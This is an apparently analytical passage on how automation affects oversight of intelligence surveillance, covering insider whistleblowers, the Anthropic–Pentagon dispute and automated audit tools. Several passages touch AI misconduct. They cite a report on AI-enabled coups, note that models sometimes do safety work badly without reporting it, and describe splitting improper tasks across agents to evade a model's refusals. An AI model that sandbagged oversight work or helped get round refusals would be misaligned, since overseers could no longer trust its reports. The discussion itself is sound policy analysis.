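Expiry dates force a review on a fixed day, and the yearly certification seems to have done this for the filter. A question left open in August was answered in February, and the remedy followed in March, just before the court had to rule. An expiry date on a whole surveillance law is a much cruder check. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing orders survive the repeal of Section 702, so tools that operate under those orders do not have to stop. FISA's power to obtain business records expired in March 2020 but continues for investigations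 that began, or offences committed, before then. The American Prospect reports that the number of unique identifiers in the information collected under it rose 324% in 2025, to more than 268,000. One order can cover many identifiers, so this need not mean more orders, but the power is plainly still in use.

Expiry dates would work better on individual tools. An agency could get permission to use a filter for a year, after which it would switch off unless a reviewer had examined its logs and renewed it. At present a doubtful tool can run while lawyers argue about it, as the NSA's system did. An expiry date would give the agency a reason to settle the argument quickly. Renewal could become a formality when hundreds of tools come up each year, so short expiry dates make most sense for tools that can single out Americans.

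Telling legislators about new tools is probably the slowest remedy. In April, with the law due to lapse on the 20th, the Trump administration told Congress about the March 2026 ruling. Wyden complained that many members still did not know about it. Committee members who receive secret notices can seldom discuss them with colleagues, and few have staff who could examine a search tool. The notices could still help them decide what to demand at the next renewal. A yearly public count of the new functions each agency reported, and how many the court examined, would give other members something to ask about without revealing what the functions do.

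## What is lost when fewer employees run surveillance

A duty to report new tools works only if the agency obeys it. When an agency hides a programme, overseers usually find out because an employee objects.

The worry about automation is that software will replace the many people large-scale surveillance has needed, and that nothing else will restrain surveillance as some of them did by refusing, delaying or telling someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, applies this reasoning to power in general. It argues that with sufficiently advanced AI, military and government leaders could replace their staff with systems loyal only to them, and would no longer need human supporters for a coup. A summary of the report notes that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants.

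Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks like weapons development and strategic planning. Surveillance is easier to automate than those tasks. A model that misreads one message in twenty would be bad at commanding an army, but it could still find most of a government's critics. So if the argument is right, it probably applies to intelligence agencies sooner than to armies.

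### How many people surveillance needed

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Not all of them watched people, since the total includes passport officers and a large guard regiment. An agency with the same ratio of full-time staff to inhabitants in the United States today would need about 1.9 million employees. The Stasi also used informers, whom the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs numbers at about 189,000. Counting both staff and informers, that makes one for every 59 inhabitants. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, estimates that there were closer to 109,000 informers, which makes the ratio about one for every 82.

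Very few of the Stasi's staff rebelled. The agency selected them for loyalty and punished disloyalty severely. Werner Teske, a Stasi captain who had planned to defect to the West, was executed in 1981. A surveillance system can therefore depend on many people without being much constrained by them.

Collecting communications stopped needing so many people long before language models existed. In the early 2000s, equipment in one locked room in San Francisco could copy a large share of the internet traffic passing through the building. But people still had to read, translate and make sense of the messages, and AI can now take over that work.

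### What insiders saw and what followed

Christopher Pyle, a former army captain, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970 that about a thousand plainclothes soldiers were watching political protests across the United States. He had learned of the programme while teaching at the Army's intelligence school. After the article appeared, he found more than a hundred former agents willing to describe what they had done. The Senate held hearings in 1971, and the Army largely shut the programme down. People the Army had watched also sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1972 because they had not shown a specific harm.

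In March 2004, James Comey, who was standing in for the sick Attorney General, refused to certify the surveillance programme that President Bush had authorised outside FISA. The programme required the Attorney General's certification about every 45 days, and Justice Department lawyers had concluded that part of it, the bulk collection of internet metadata, lacked a sound legal basis. Bush renewed the programme without Comey's signature, but backed down within days after Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several other senior officials threatened to resign. The internet collection stopped until July, when the government persuaded the FISC to allow it under a court order, well before it brought the rest of the programme to the court.

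In 2003, AT&T technician Mark Klein came across wiring documents showing that splitters on the company's cables sent a copy of the traffic to the locked room in San Francisco. He later gave the documents to journalists and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued AT&T in January 2006. Congress granted the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, in the same law that created Section 702, and the lawsuit failed.

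Edward Snowden had unusually wide access to NSA files because he administered computer systems. In 2013 he gave journalists documents that included a FISC order requiring a phone company to hand over all its customers' call records every day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit this, and Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

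These cases support the claim that insiders can check surveillance, but the check was slow and unreliable. The bulk collection of phone records began in 2001, twelve years before Snowden's disclosures. The lawyers took more than two years to object, and what they stopped soon resumed on a new legal basis. There may also be programmes that no insider exposed, which would not appear on any list of cases.

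The four cases began with a teacher, a group of lawyers, a technician and a systems administrator, none of whom had the job of reading intercepted messages. An agency would still need most of these people if software replaced its analysts. The Attorney General's signature mattered because the programme's rules required it, and automation does not remove such a requirement unless someone changes the rules.

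Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked a 2003 memo in which the NSA asked for British help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. In 2008 two former military linguists said publicly that they had listened to American soldiers and aid workers in the Middle East phoning home. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, refused to take part in further surveillance of Palestinians. Pyle also relied on the agents who had done the surveillance to confirm his story. Software can now transcribe, translate and summarise, so jobs like these are the most likely to be automated.

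### The lawful ways to report

An American intelligence employee can take a concern to a supervisor, an agency lawyer or an inspector general. A 1998 law also lets employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to the congressional intelligence committees. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and pass it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow directions on how to do so securely.

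This process gives the agency head a chance to block the complaint. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" under the law. Congress received it after the delay became public, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

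Reporting can also be risky for the employee. In 2002 several former NSA officials complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance project, and Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigation. The FBI later raided their homes during a leak inquiry. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept, but they dropped those charges in 2011 and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Retaliation is now illegal, and Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. But employees must mostly seek a remedy inside the executive branch rather than in court.

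The official channels are weakest when the government's lawyers have already approved a programme. The FISC had authorised the collection of phone records and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an employee who complained to them would have told them nothing new. Senator Wyden also knew, but secrecy rules kept him from contradicting James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, when Clapper told him at a public hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

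The public record probably makes these channels look worse than they are, because complaints that an agency quietly resolves seldom become public. The press often gets involved when the channels fail, and sometimes when they partly work. The FISC's March 2026 ruling on filter tools became publicly known on 9 April because The New York Times obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to members of Congress, according to The American Prospect. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee then asked the government to release the opinion within 15 days, but it did not. Nobody had to leak a secret document, but judges and officials still had to write down what was wrong.

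### Fewer people who each see more

After Snowden's disclosures, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the agency planned to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation. If each administrator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a serious abuse, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would do so is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 administrators, it is 10%.

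But the remaining 100 would probably each see more. Snowden's case shows how much one administrator can see. If each becomes ten times as likely to notice and expose the abuse, the chance returns to 63%. Automation therefore weakens this check only if the staff shrinks faster than each remaining person's chance of exposing the abuse grows.

With fewer employees, an agency's abuses are probably less likely to be exposed from inside. An agency that keeps one employee in ten can choose the most loyal, and after a leak it has a strong reason to restrict what each of them can open. The remaining staff may also see only a model's summary of the material, which may not reveal that the people under surveillance are protesters. But cutting staff also reduces the number of people who can abuse their access. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general reported 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse in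 about ten years, several involving employees who spied on partners or former partners.

AI also adds new witnesses, because people have to install the models, connect them to databases and test them. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on prompts that imitate real tasks before the Pentagon uses it. If an agency wanted a model to rank protesters by influence, someone would probably have to write a test for that and might object. But testers who see what a system can do may never learn how the agency uses it.

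Logs can outlast people's memories, just as the Stasi's files outlasted the Stasi. Its staff tried to destroy the files in 1989, but citizens occupied its offices, and about 111 kilometres of records survived. Most of the Stasi's victims could read their files only after the government had fallen. A log helps while abuse is happening only if someone independent reads it, so it is useful for regular inspections but doesn't alert anyone by itself.

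### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers could also become a check, because an agency that replaces analysts with a model depends on the company that makes the model. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of this so far.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree,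 and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

The Pentagon argues that the commander-in-chief and the officials under him should control military operations, and that a company should not have a veto over lawful ones. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A senior Pentagon official said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception, and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Government lawyers told the court that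 AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic replied that a promise to obey laws written before AI gives too little protection. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

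Both sides treat Anthropic's limit as stricter than the law, but they dispute whether a company may impose it. The Pentagon has a point, since voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers, and another company could use its terms to block something the public wants. But a supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose does not control the military as long as the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. It would be better for Congress to set the limit, but it has not done so.

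The courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, and found that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different procurement law. It held that Defense Secretary Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still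 pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limit on surveillance, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which it has done. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by early September, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to move the rest by October.

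OpenAI's contract may have kept some of the limit. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through purchased personal data. But it ties the limit to existing law, and another clause rules out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. In Just Security, former officials urged Congress to ask what "intentionally" and "unconstrained" mean. The public dispute over Anthropic may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without any such clause, though there is no direct evidence of this.

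Suppliers are also poorly placed to notice misuse. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it would not have known if someone had broken the surveillance limit. Asking questions could also harm a supplier. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included a remark by one of the company's executives, who had questioned the use of its technology in one operation to another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but other suppliers may now hesitate to ask.

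The dispute did make domestic surveillance with AI a public issue before anyone had shown that the Pentagon was doing it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, which suggests that some engineers at the remaining suppliers would object to such a project if they learned of it. The public is less likely to learn of it from the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that The Intercept had to sue to get records of AI companies' military work.

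### Whether the software itself should refuse

If software replaces people who might have refused an unlawful order, developers could train it to refuse as well. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might. But the document covers Anthropic's general models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

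A model has some advantages over a human objector. It has no career or family that an official could threaten. If it reliably refuses a type of request, every copy refuses, so the official can't get around the refusal by turning to another copy, as they might by turning to a more obedient employee.

The uniform behavior of the copies is also a weakness. A thousand analysts have different consciences, and any one of them can expose an abuse. Using many copies of one model is closer to relying on a single analyst's judgment, and the agency can test the model before using it. If the model refuses a request, the agency can reword the request, retrain the model where it has the means, or buy another.

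A model also often lacks the facts to judge whether an order is lawful. A request to list everyone who wrote to the missile-parts buyer in Istanbul could be routine intelligence work or the start of something improper, and the model may be unable to check. Refusing too readily obstructs legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. But if the model refuses too rarely, an official can split an improper job into steps that each look harmless, with one agent labelling messages, another searching them and a third ranking the names.

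Many of the most controversial programmes also had legal approval. A model trained to obey the law would probably have helped to collect Americans' phone records, because a court had ordered the phone company to hand them over. It would have needed its own view of what the law should be in order to refuse, and the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies would apply again.

Reporting to outsiders is riskier than refusing. A model could leak real secrets because it misunderstood an operation, or because a foreign service had planted messages to mislead it. If a model handled a million requests a day and wrongly reported only one in 10,000, it would send 100 false reports daily. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now.

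A model could instead report to an inspector general, who is cleared to see the secrets and can check the facts. At ten minutes each, two or three people could screen 100 reports a day. Part of this system already exists. The version of Claude built for national security work gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If only the agency can see the scores, an official who orders something unlawful may also control who reads the warning.

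## Whether overseers can scale with their own automated tools

An oversight body that runs its own software on an agency's records doesn't have to wait for a warning from the agency's staff or models. With such software, reviewers could read about a hundredth as much as a full review requires and still find most of the misuse that leaves a trace. The software is much less effective against a careful employee or an agency whose logs are incomplete. There is little public evidence that oversight bodies use it, seven years after Vieth and Wetzling proposed it in detail.

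### How the tools would work

The agency's systems log what people and programs do with the data. The overseer's software compares the logs with the rules and with past behaviour, and inspectors investigate whatever it flags. The number of inspectors needed then depends on the number of flags, which can grow much more slowly than the number of searches if the software is good.

This method works best for time limits on keeping data, because the agency either deleted an item on time or did not. If the agency may keep the Ohio engineer's email for five years, software can report the email the day after the limit passes if it is still there. Vieth and Wetzling also want a deletion monitor to look for unusual peaks in deletions, such as a clear-out just after inspectors announce a visit.

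Their warrant tracker would tag each item with the warrant under which the agency collected it. An inspector could then trace a finished report back to the original warrant and check whether it allowed that use. The tracker could also find warrants the agency never used and applications that repeat stock reasons. Members of bodies that approve warrants complained to Vieth and Wetzling about such copying, which is hard to spot from memory in a country like France, where the oversight body gave more than 73,000 opinions on surveillance requests in 2018.

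A third tool would flag risky transfers of data to foreign services. The Dutch agencies already assess each foreign partner in writing, on criteria such as reliability and level of data protection. Vieth and Wetzling suggest storing the result as a risk level in the agency's system, so that software could pick out every transfer to a high-risk partner.

These tools mostly check records against a rule. Pattern detection instead looks for unusual activity, such as an analyst suddenly running far more searches or a surprising number of people opening the same file. It can use simple averages or machine learning. Some programs can also replay a user's actions in order, so an inspector can look for an innocent explanation before accusing anyone.

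The FBI's record suggests that simple rule checks could find most ordinary violations. Of the 127 queries that broke a rule in the first year of full review, 109 were typing errors, overly broad searches or procedural breaches such as a missing approval. Software could find nearly all of these by comparing each search with its approval form. The other 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis, and a reviewer has to read the reasons for each search to find them.

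Even this comparison is difficult, because FBI employees upload the approval form to a separate case-management system and some forget. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the form should be part of the search system, but the FBI's main search system, which they called "antiquated", "clunky" and "brittle", is too old for the change. The FBI plans to replace it but has no precise date.

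### Which oversight bodies use them

According to about:intel, 18 oversight bodies from 16 countries met in The Hague in December 2019 to discuss how to keep up with technology. A few already had their own tools, though these were fairly simple.

Denmark's oversight board, which had a secretariat of nine, kept a spreadsheet that gave each intelligence system a risk score from 0 to 12. A system scored higher if the agency didn't check it properly, if earlier checks had found errors, or if the board had never inspected it. On several questions, "unknown" scored as badly as the worst known answer, so an agency couldn't lower a system's score by withholding the answer. The scores helped the board decide where to send inspectors, but they did not detect violations.

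The Swedish inspectorate reportedly ran statistics on how much material agencies deleted, which is close to the proposed deletion monitor. British inspectors could search the system containing MI5's requests to use bulk communications data, for example to find every request that included the word "journalist". The Dutch oversight body, CTIVD, said in its report for 2018 that it was exploring software to compare the data the agencies processed and flag anything that deviated from the standard.

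More recent reports describe technical staff and access more clearly than automated checking. EOS-utvalget's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) says that the Norwegian oversight committee has 27 full-time staff, including a technology department, and carried out 18 inspections in the year. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) says that its inspectors have direct access to all relevant systems of the two Dutch intelligence services. The methods it describes are mostly human. Inspectors look through the services' systems, interview staff and meet the services' technology chiefs every quarter. At least twice a year they also check a sample of decisions about whether to disclose newly found software flaws. In September 2025 CTIVD announced an inquiry into how the services use AI.

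The Dutch case is a fair test of the optimistic view because CTIVD has had both the access and the interest for years. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026), CTIVD found in 2026 that too many people had access to bulk datasets, and that the services kept data too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow. Software is well suited to checking who has access and how long data is kept. CTIVD found these two problems through an inquiry that began in September 2024, and automated monitoring might have found them sooner.

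In their response, the AIVD and MIVD, the civilian and military services, promised to log more of what happens in their systems. They are also building an application that automatically ends access to data when the permission expires. This is better than an alert because it prevents the violation. But it is the services' own software, and CTIVD would still have to check that it works.

New Zealand is at an earlier stage. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026), the country's inspector-general, reports that the two agencies use AI for tasks such as sorting large or messy data for people to analyse, but have not let it make decisions. Horsley has begun discussing with the agencies how to build support for independent oversight into the new systems while there are still few such systems.

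Some oversight bodies may use more automation than they admit, since publishing what the software looks for would help people avoid it. Lack of money is probably a bigger obstacle. Vieth and Wetzling suspected that most European countries spent less than 1% as much on expanding oversight as on intelligence. Germany's three federal services had a budget of roughly €1.4 billion in 2018, and the staff serving two of the main oversight bodies had €3 million. An office of nine or 27 people can buy a log-analysis program, but it will struggle to adapt one to dozens of secret databases and keep it working.

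### The FBI's Navigator tools

The most detailed public account of such tools concerns the FBI's internal auditors, who answer to the agency they check. They paid a contractor to build Query Navigator, a dashboard that shows who has searched Section 702 data and lets users sort the records and produce reports. A second version shows lawyers in each field office the searches made by that office. Both came into use shortly after the 2024 law.

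The inspector general said the tools gave managers "valuable near real-time data", and one field-office lawyer expected them to become "invaluable". These judgements rest on demonstrations and users' testimony, not on a count of violations the tools revealed. Navigator also displays searches after they have happened, so someone still has to notice when one looks wrong.

The users the inspector general lists all work for the FBI, as auditors, lawyers or senior managers. The Justice Department's reviewers are more independent, but they still rely on logs that the FBI sends them each week, so they see the searches later.

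The auditors also developed a Query Assistant, which they planned to launch in August 2025. An employee enters a proposed search and the reason for it, and the tool rates the risk that the search would break the rules as low, medium or high. It recognises likely American identifiers, such as US phone and passport numbers, and prompts the employee to confirm the label if it seems wrong. It also compares the search with past violations that the government has reported to the FISC.

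Several witnesses feared that making people use the tool would discourage searching even more. It could also help a dishonest employee, who, if allowed unlimited tries, could keep rewording a false reason until the score was low. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help users write reasons that follow the rules. If auditors used the same scoring to choose which searches to check, the false reason would already have passed. Their software should therefore use different tests, which employees can't try out.

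Others in the government have also pushed for automated checking. In 2023 PCLOB recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to supplement its manual audits. The 2024 law then required the director of national intelligence to study near-real-time monitoring of FBI compliance, including what each option would cost and whether the FBI could introduce it within a year. The study went to the congressional committees in July 2025. The inspector general says the age of the FBI's main search system has held back new compliance technology, so automated checking may depend largely on what the FBI builds into that system's replacement.

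### Three million searches and 300 abuses

Suppose an agency runs three million searches in a year, about as many as the FBI's U.S.-person queries in 2021, and 300 of them are abuses. A tool flags 90% of the abuses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper searches. It would produce 30,267 flags, of which 270 are abuses and 29,997 are false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 5,000 hours, or three full-time reviewers. Reviewing all three million searches at the same pace would take more than 300 reviewers.

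Only one flag in 112 is a real case of abuse. The share of flags that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of searches that are abuses, s is the share of abuses the tool flags, and f is the share of proper searches it flags by mistake. Because p is one in 10,000 here, even a small f produces far more false alarms than real cases.

| Proper searches wrongly flagged | Total flags | Full-time reviewers | Real cases among the flags |
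|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150,255 | 16 | About 1 in 560 |
| 1% | 30,267 | 3 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 3,270 | 0.3 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 570 | 0.06 | About 1 in 2 |

Only one in 112 flagged searches is an abuse, but the tool still lets reviewers find about 90 times as many abuses per hour of reading as random sampling would. The 30,267 flagged searches contain 270 abuses, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three.

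The table assumes that a tool always catches 90% of abuses, which is generous, because making a tool stricter to avoid false alarms usually makes it miss more abuses. Vieth and Wetzling warn that broad search patterns can overwhelm an oversight body with false alerts, while very specific ones may produce no alerts.

The same tool does much better when violations are more common. The Justice Department's samples suggest that about 600 of every 100,000 FBI searches labelled as foreign are about Americans. A tool with the same error rates would flag 540 of these mislabelled searches and 994 correctly labelled ones, so more than a third of its flags would be right. Checking all 1,534 would take about 256 hours. Finding mislabelled searches is probably the best use for automated checking at the FBI today, because people already read all the searches labelled as American but only samples of the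 rest. The Query Assistant's ability to recognise American identifiers would be a good starting point.

### Records that never reach the software

All of these figures depend on the log containing every search. The FBI's participants filter ran searches that the system did not record, so software checking the logs would have found nothing wrong. Justice Department lawyers sometimes watch FBI employees use the search system during office visits and training, and have noticed several problem functions that way. The FBI later changed the filter so that it records each search and prompts users for the usual reason, and switched it back on in 2025.

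The FBI's auditors also lacked part of the record, even though they work inside the agency. They did not receive logs from the FBI's second search system until March 2025, almost a year after they began auditing every U.S.-person query. A pattern detector could not have found problems in the missing logs.

Even with a complete log, an inspector can't tell whether anything improper happened if the entries record only "file changed", and not who changed the file or what they changed. Emil Bock Greve, head of the Danish board's secretariat, said in 2019 that overseers must check the logging tools to be sure the logs are complete and correct.

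Inspectors could check whether a log is complete by running test searches of their own. They could retrieve a set of dummy messages through every search form, menu and filter in a system, then see which searches appear in the log. A dozen tests of the participants filter would have shown that it left no record. The inspectors would have to run the tests on the agency's live system, because an agency that prepares the log can leave lines out of the copy it sends.

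Overseers would also need to know which systems exist. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, from interface, recommends a compulsory inventory of databases, including those that agencies use on private companies' servers. The Danish board ran extra inspections when it suspected that its own list was incomplete. Vieth and Wetzling note that the check can be as simple as counting the servers in a room.

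### Misuse that looks normal

Pattern detection works best against unusual behavior. The FBI analyst who searched for more than 19,000 political donors in one batch would have stood out in almost any log, but an employee who looks up a former partner once during a working day, between forty proper searches, would not stand out.

Software that learns from past behaviour can learn to treat mistakes as normal. In an audit of FBI searches made in 2020 and 2021, 18% failed the legal standard, often because employees misunderstood it. A program trained on those logs would have treated such searches as ordinary. It might also have flagged the first office to follow the rules properly, because that office's searches would have looked unusual.

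This weakness is worst when the misuse is official policy. If managers tell a whole unit to search for protest organisers, nobody in the unit looks unusual compared with their colleagues. A detector might flag the change in the first weeks, but after a few months the searches become part of its baseline.

Overseers can reduce the problem by adding fixed rules. Their software could compare every search term with a list of politicians, judges, journalists and activists, and flag any match, even if such searches are normal for the agency. Vieth and Wetzling suggest a similar way to test filters, using lists of terms that overseers need not show the agency. Keeping the list secret would make it harder to evade, but the list would itself be sensitive and would not protect a private person like the engineer in Ohio.

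### What language models could read

Older software can check that an employee wrote a reason for a search, or that two reasons use the same words. A language model can also compare the reason with other documents, and a reviewer would use that comparison to find searches that lacked a factual basis.

Suppose an FBI employee justifies a search for the engineer by saying that the engineer discussed missile parts with the target in Istanbul. A model could look through the case file for that conversation and give the reviewer the passage and its location. If it found only an exchange about a conference dinner, it would flag the search. It could do this for every search, and the reviewer would need to check only a few quoted lines each time.

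This could help full review catch invented reasons, because an employee would have to falsify the case file as well as the approval form. The method fails if the employee wrote the file, or if the file contains so little detail that almost any reason would fit.

Caputo (2026) makes the general argument for such tools in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Earlier technology gave overseers more records, but scarce experts still had to read them. AI could let courts, Congress and the public question large records at a much lower cost per question, and test an agency's evidence instead of just confirming that the paperwork exists. Caputo writes about ordinary government agencies, whose records are far more open than those of the intelligence services, and accepts that the tools would need testing in each field.

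How accurately a model would check FBI searches is still uncertain. The nearest example is the Query Assistant, but the inspector general's report came out before anyone could measure the tool's effect. One witness already doubted the accuracy of its scores. AI developers have also found that models sometimes do safety-related work badly without reporting it, so a model's finding of no problems is weak evidence on its own.

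The Justice Department could run a good test with records it already has. Its lawyers have read 9,089 queries and recorded which ones broke the rules. The department could give a model the same material without the lawyers' conclusions and compare the results. The test would measure false alarms well, because almost 9,000 of the queries were proper. It would measure missed violations less precisely. Even if the model caught all 18 queries that lacked a factual basis, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The lawyers may also have overlooked some violations, and if the model found them, they would be scored as false alarms.

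### When reviewers trust the tool too much

A tool's mistakes matter more if people stop checking it. Witnesses told the inspector general that an employee might drop a proper search because the Query Assistant rated it high risk, when a conversation with a lawyer would have fixed the wording. For an overseer, the more dangerous mistake is to assume that a search is proper because the software didn't flag it.

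Psychologists have found both kinds of error in other settings. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid, because they missed events it did not report and followed it when it was wrong.

Rare cases are also easy to miss even when they are in plain view. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a justification is a different task, but an inspector has a similar reason to expect nothing when only one flag in 112 is real. If inspectors missed 30% of the flagged abuses, they would find 189 of the original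 300 rather than 270.

Checking a random sample of unflagged searches is sensible, but it won't reveal how many rare abuses the tool misses. In the example, the tool misses 30 abuses among almost three million unflagged searches, so a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of including even one.

An overseer would learn more from planted cases. A separate team could add 100 invented abuses to a copy of the log, then count how many the tool flags and how many of those the inspectors recognise. If the tool flagged 90, its true detection rate for abuses of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. Inspectors who know that some flagged cases are planted also have a reason to keep reading carefully. But the test covers only the kinds of abuse the team has thought of.

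### Testing the search software itself

When a model's answer to an innocent-looking question names an American, an overseer may not be able to tell from the log and so has to examine how the system behaves.

Vieth and Wetzling propose that inspectors test filters by scanning stored data for things a filter should have removed, such as domestic phone numbers in a database of foreign communications. A model that searches by meaning needs a broader test. Inspectors could ask it 1,000 standard questions about foreign targets and count how often the answers identify Americans, and how often those Americans had any real connection to the question.

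The cost of such tests depends on how many systems the agency has and how often they change, and barely on how many searches people run. Caputo's proposal that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI relies on the same advantage. Under it, each system would have a file recording its purpose, test results and versions, and a significant change to the model would trigger a new legal process. Horsley found that the New Zealand agencies' guidance on AI was spread across their document systems, and wants one current, easy-to-find source for each tool.

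A system can pass these tests and still answer an improper question from an official, so overseers would also need the logs. They would have to repeat the tests whenever an agency changed models, which may happen several times a year. Still, an office of 27 people, which could never read three million searches, could plausibly test ten systems every quarter.

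## What financial supervision shows about automated oversight

Financial regulators already use software to monitor far more activity than their staff could review, which makes them the closest precedent for automated oversight of intelligence agencies. Their systems can record and link hundreds of billions of automated actions a day. But regulators have advantages that intelligence overseers mostly lack, especially records of the same action from several separate parties. Even with these advantages, regulators have sometimes ignored warnings already in their files.

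### How suptech works

Regulators call these tools supervisory technology, or suptech. They require firms to report in a standard format, and software rejects reports with missing or impossible values. The software then links records that describe the same loan, trade or customer, and flags the ones that look wrong. Staff investigate the flagged records and decide whether to question the firm.

Regulators use suptech mostly for the early steps of supervision. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions surveyed in 2025 used suptech, 20 of them to collect and check data and 17 to analyse it. AI was much less common. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024*, based on answers from 139 authorities in 100 countries, describes authorities moving from pilot projects to full-scale use. It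 may overstate this progress, because the lab helps regulators build such tools and authorities keen on suptech may be more likely to answer its survey.

A common reporting format is a sensible first step, because software can't compare two banks that grade the same risk on different scales. American intelligence agencies have the same problem with their search counts, which the NSA and the CIA compile differently.

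### One trade through the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. Regulators had to piece together records from separate systems, which was slow and prone to error, and they took almost five months to publish a full explanation. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, required the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, to build a single record of every order. The operators of this record, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), reported that it was fully working in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC required it.

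Suppose the engineer in Ohio buys 200 shares in a maker of missile parts two days before the company announces a large contract. In a simple case, CAT receives four reports.

| Event | Who reports it | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer places an order | The broker | The share, quantity, price limit and time, with a code for the account |
| The broker sends the order to an exchange | The broker | The destination and an identifier for the order |
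| The order arrives | The exchange | The same identifier, with the exchange's own time |
| The exchange finds a seller | The exchange | The price, the quantity and the seller's order |

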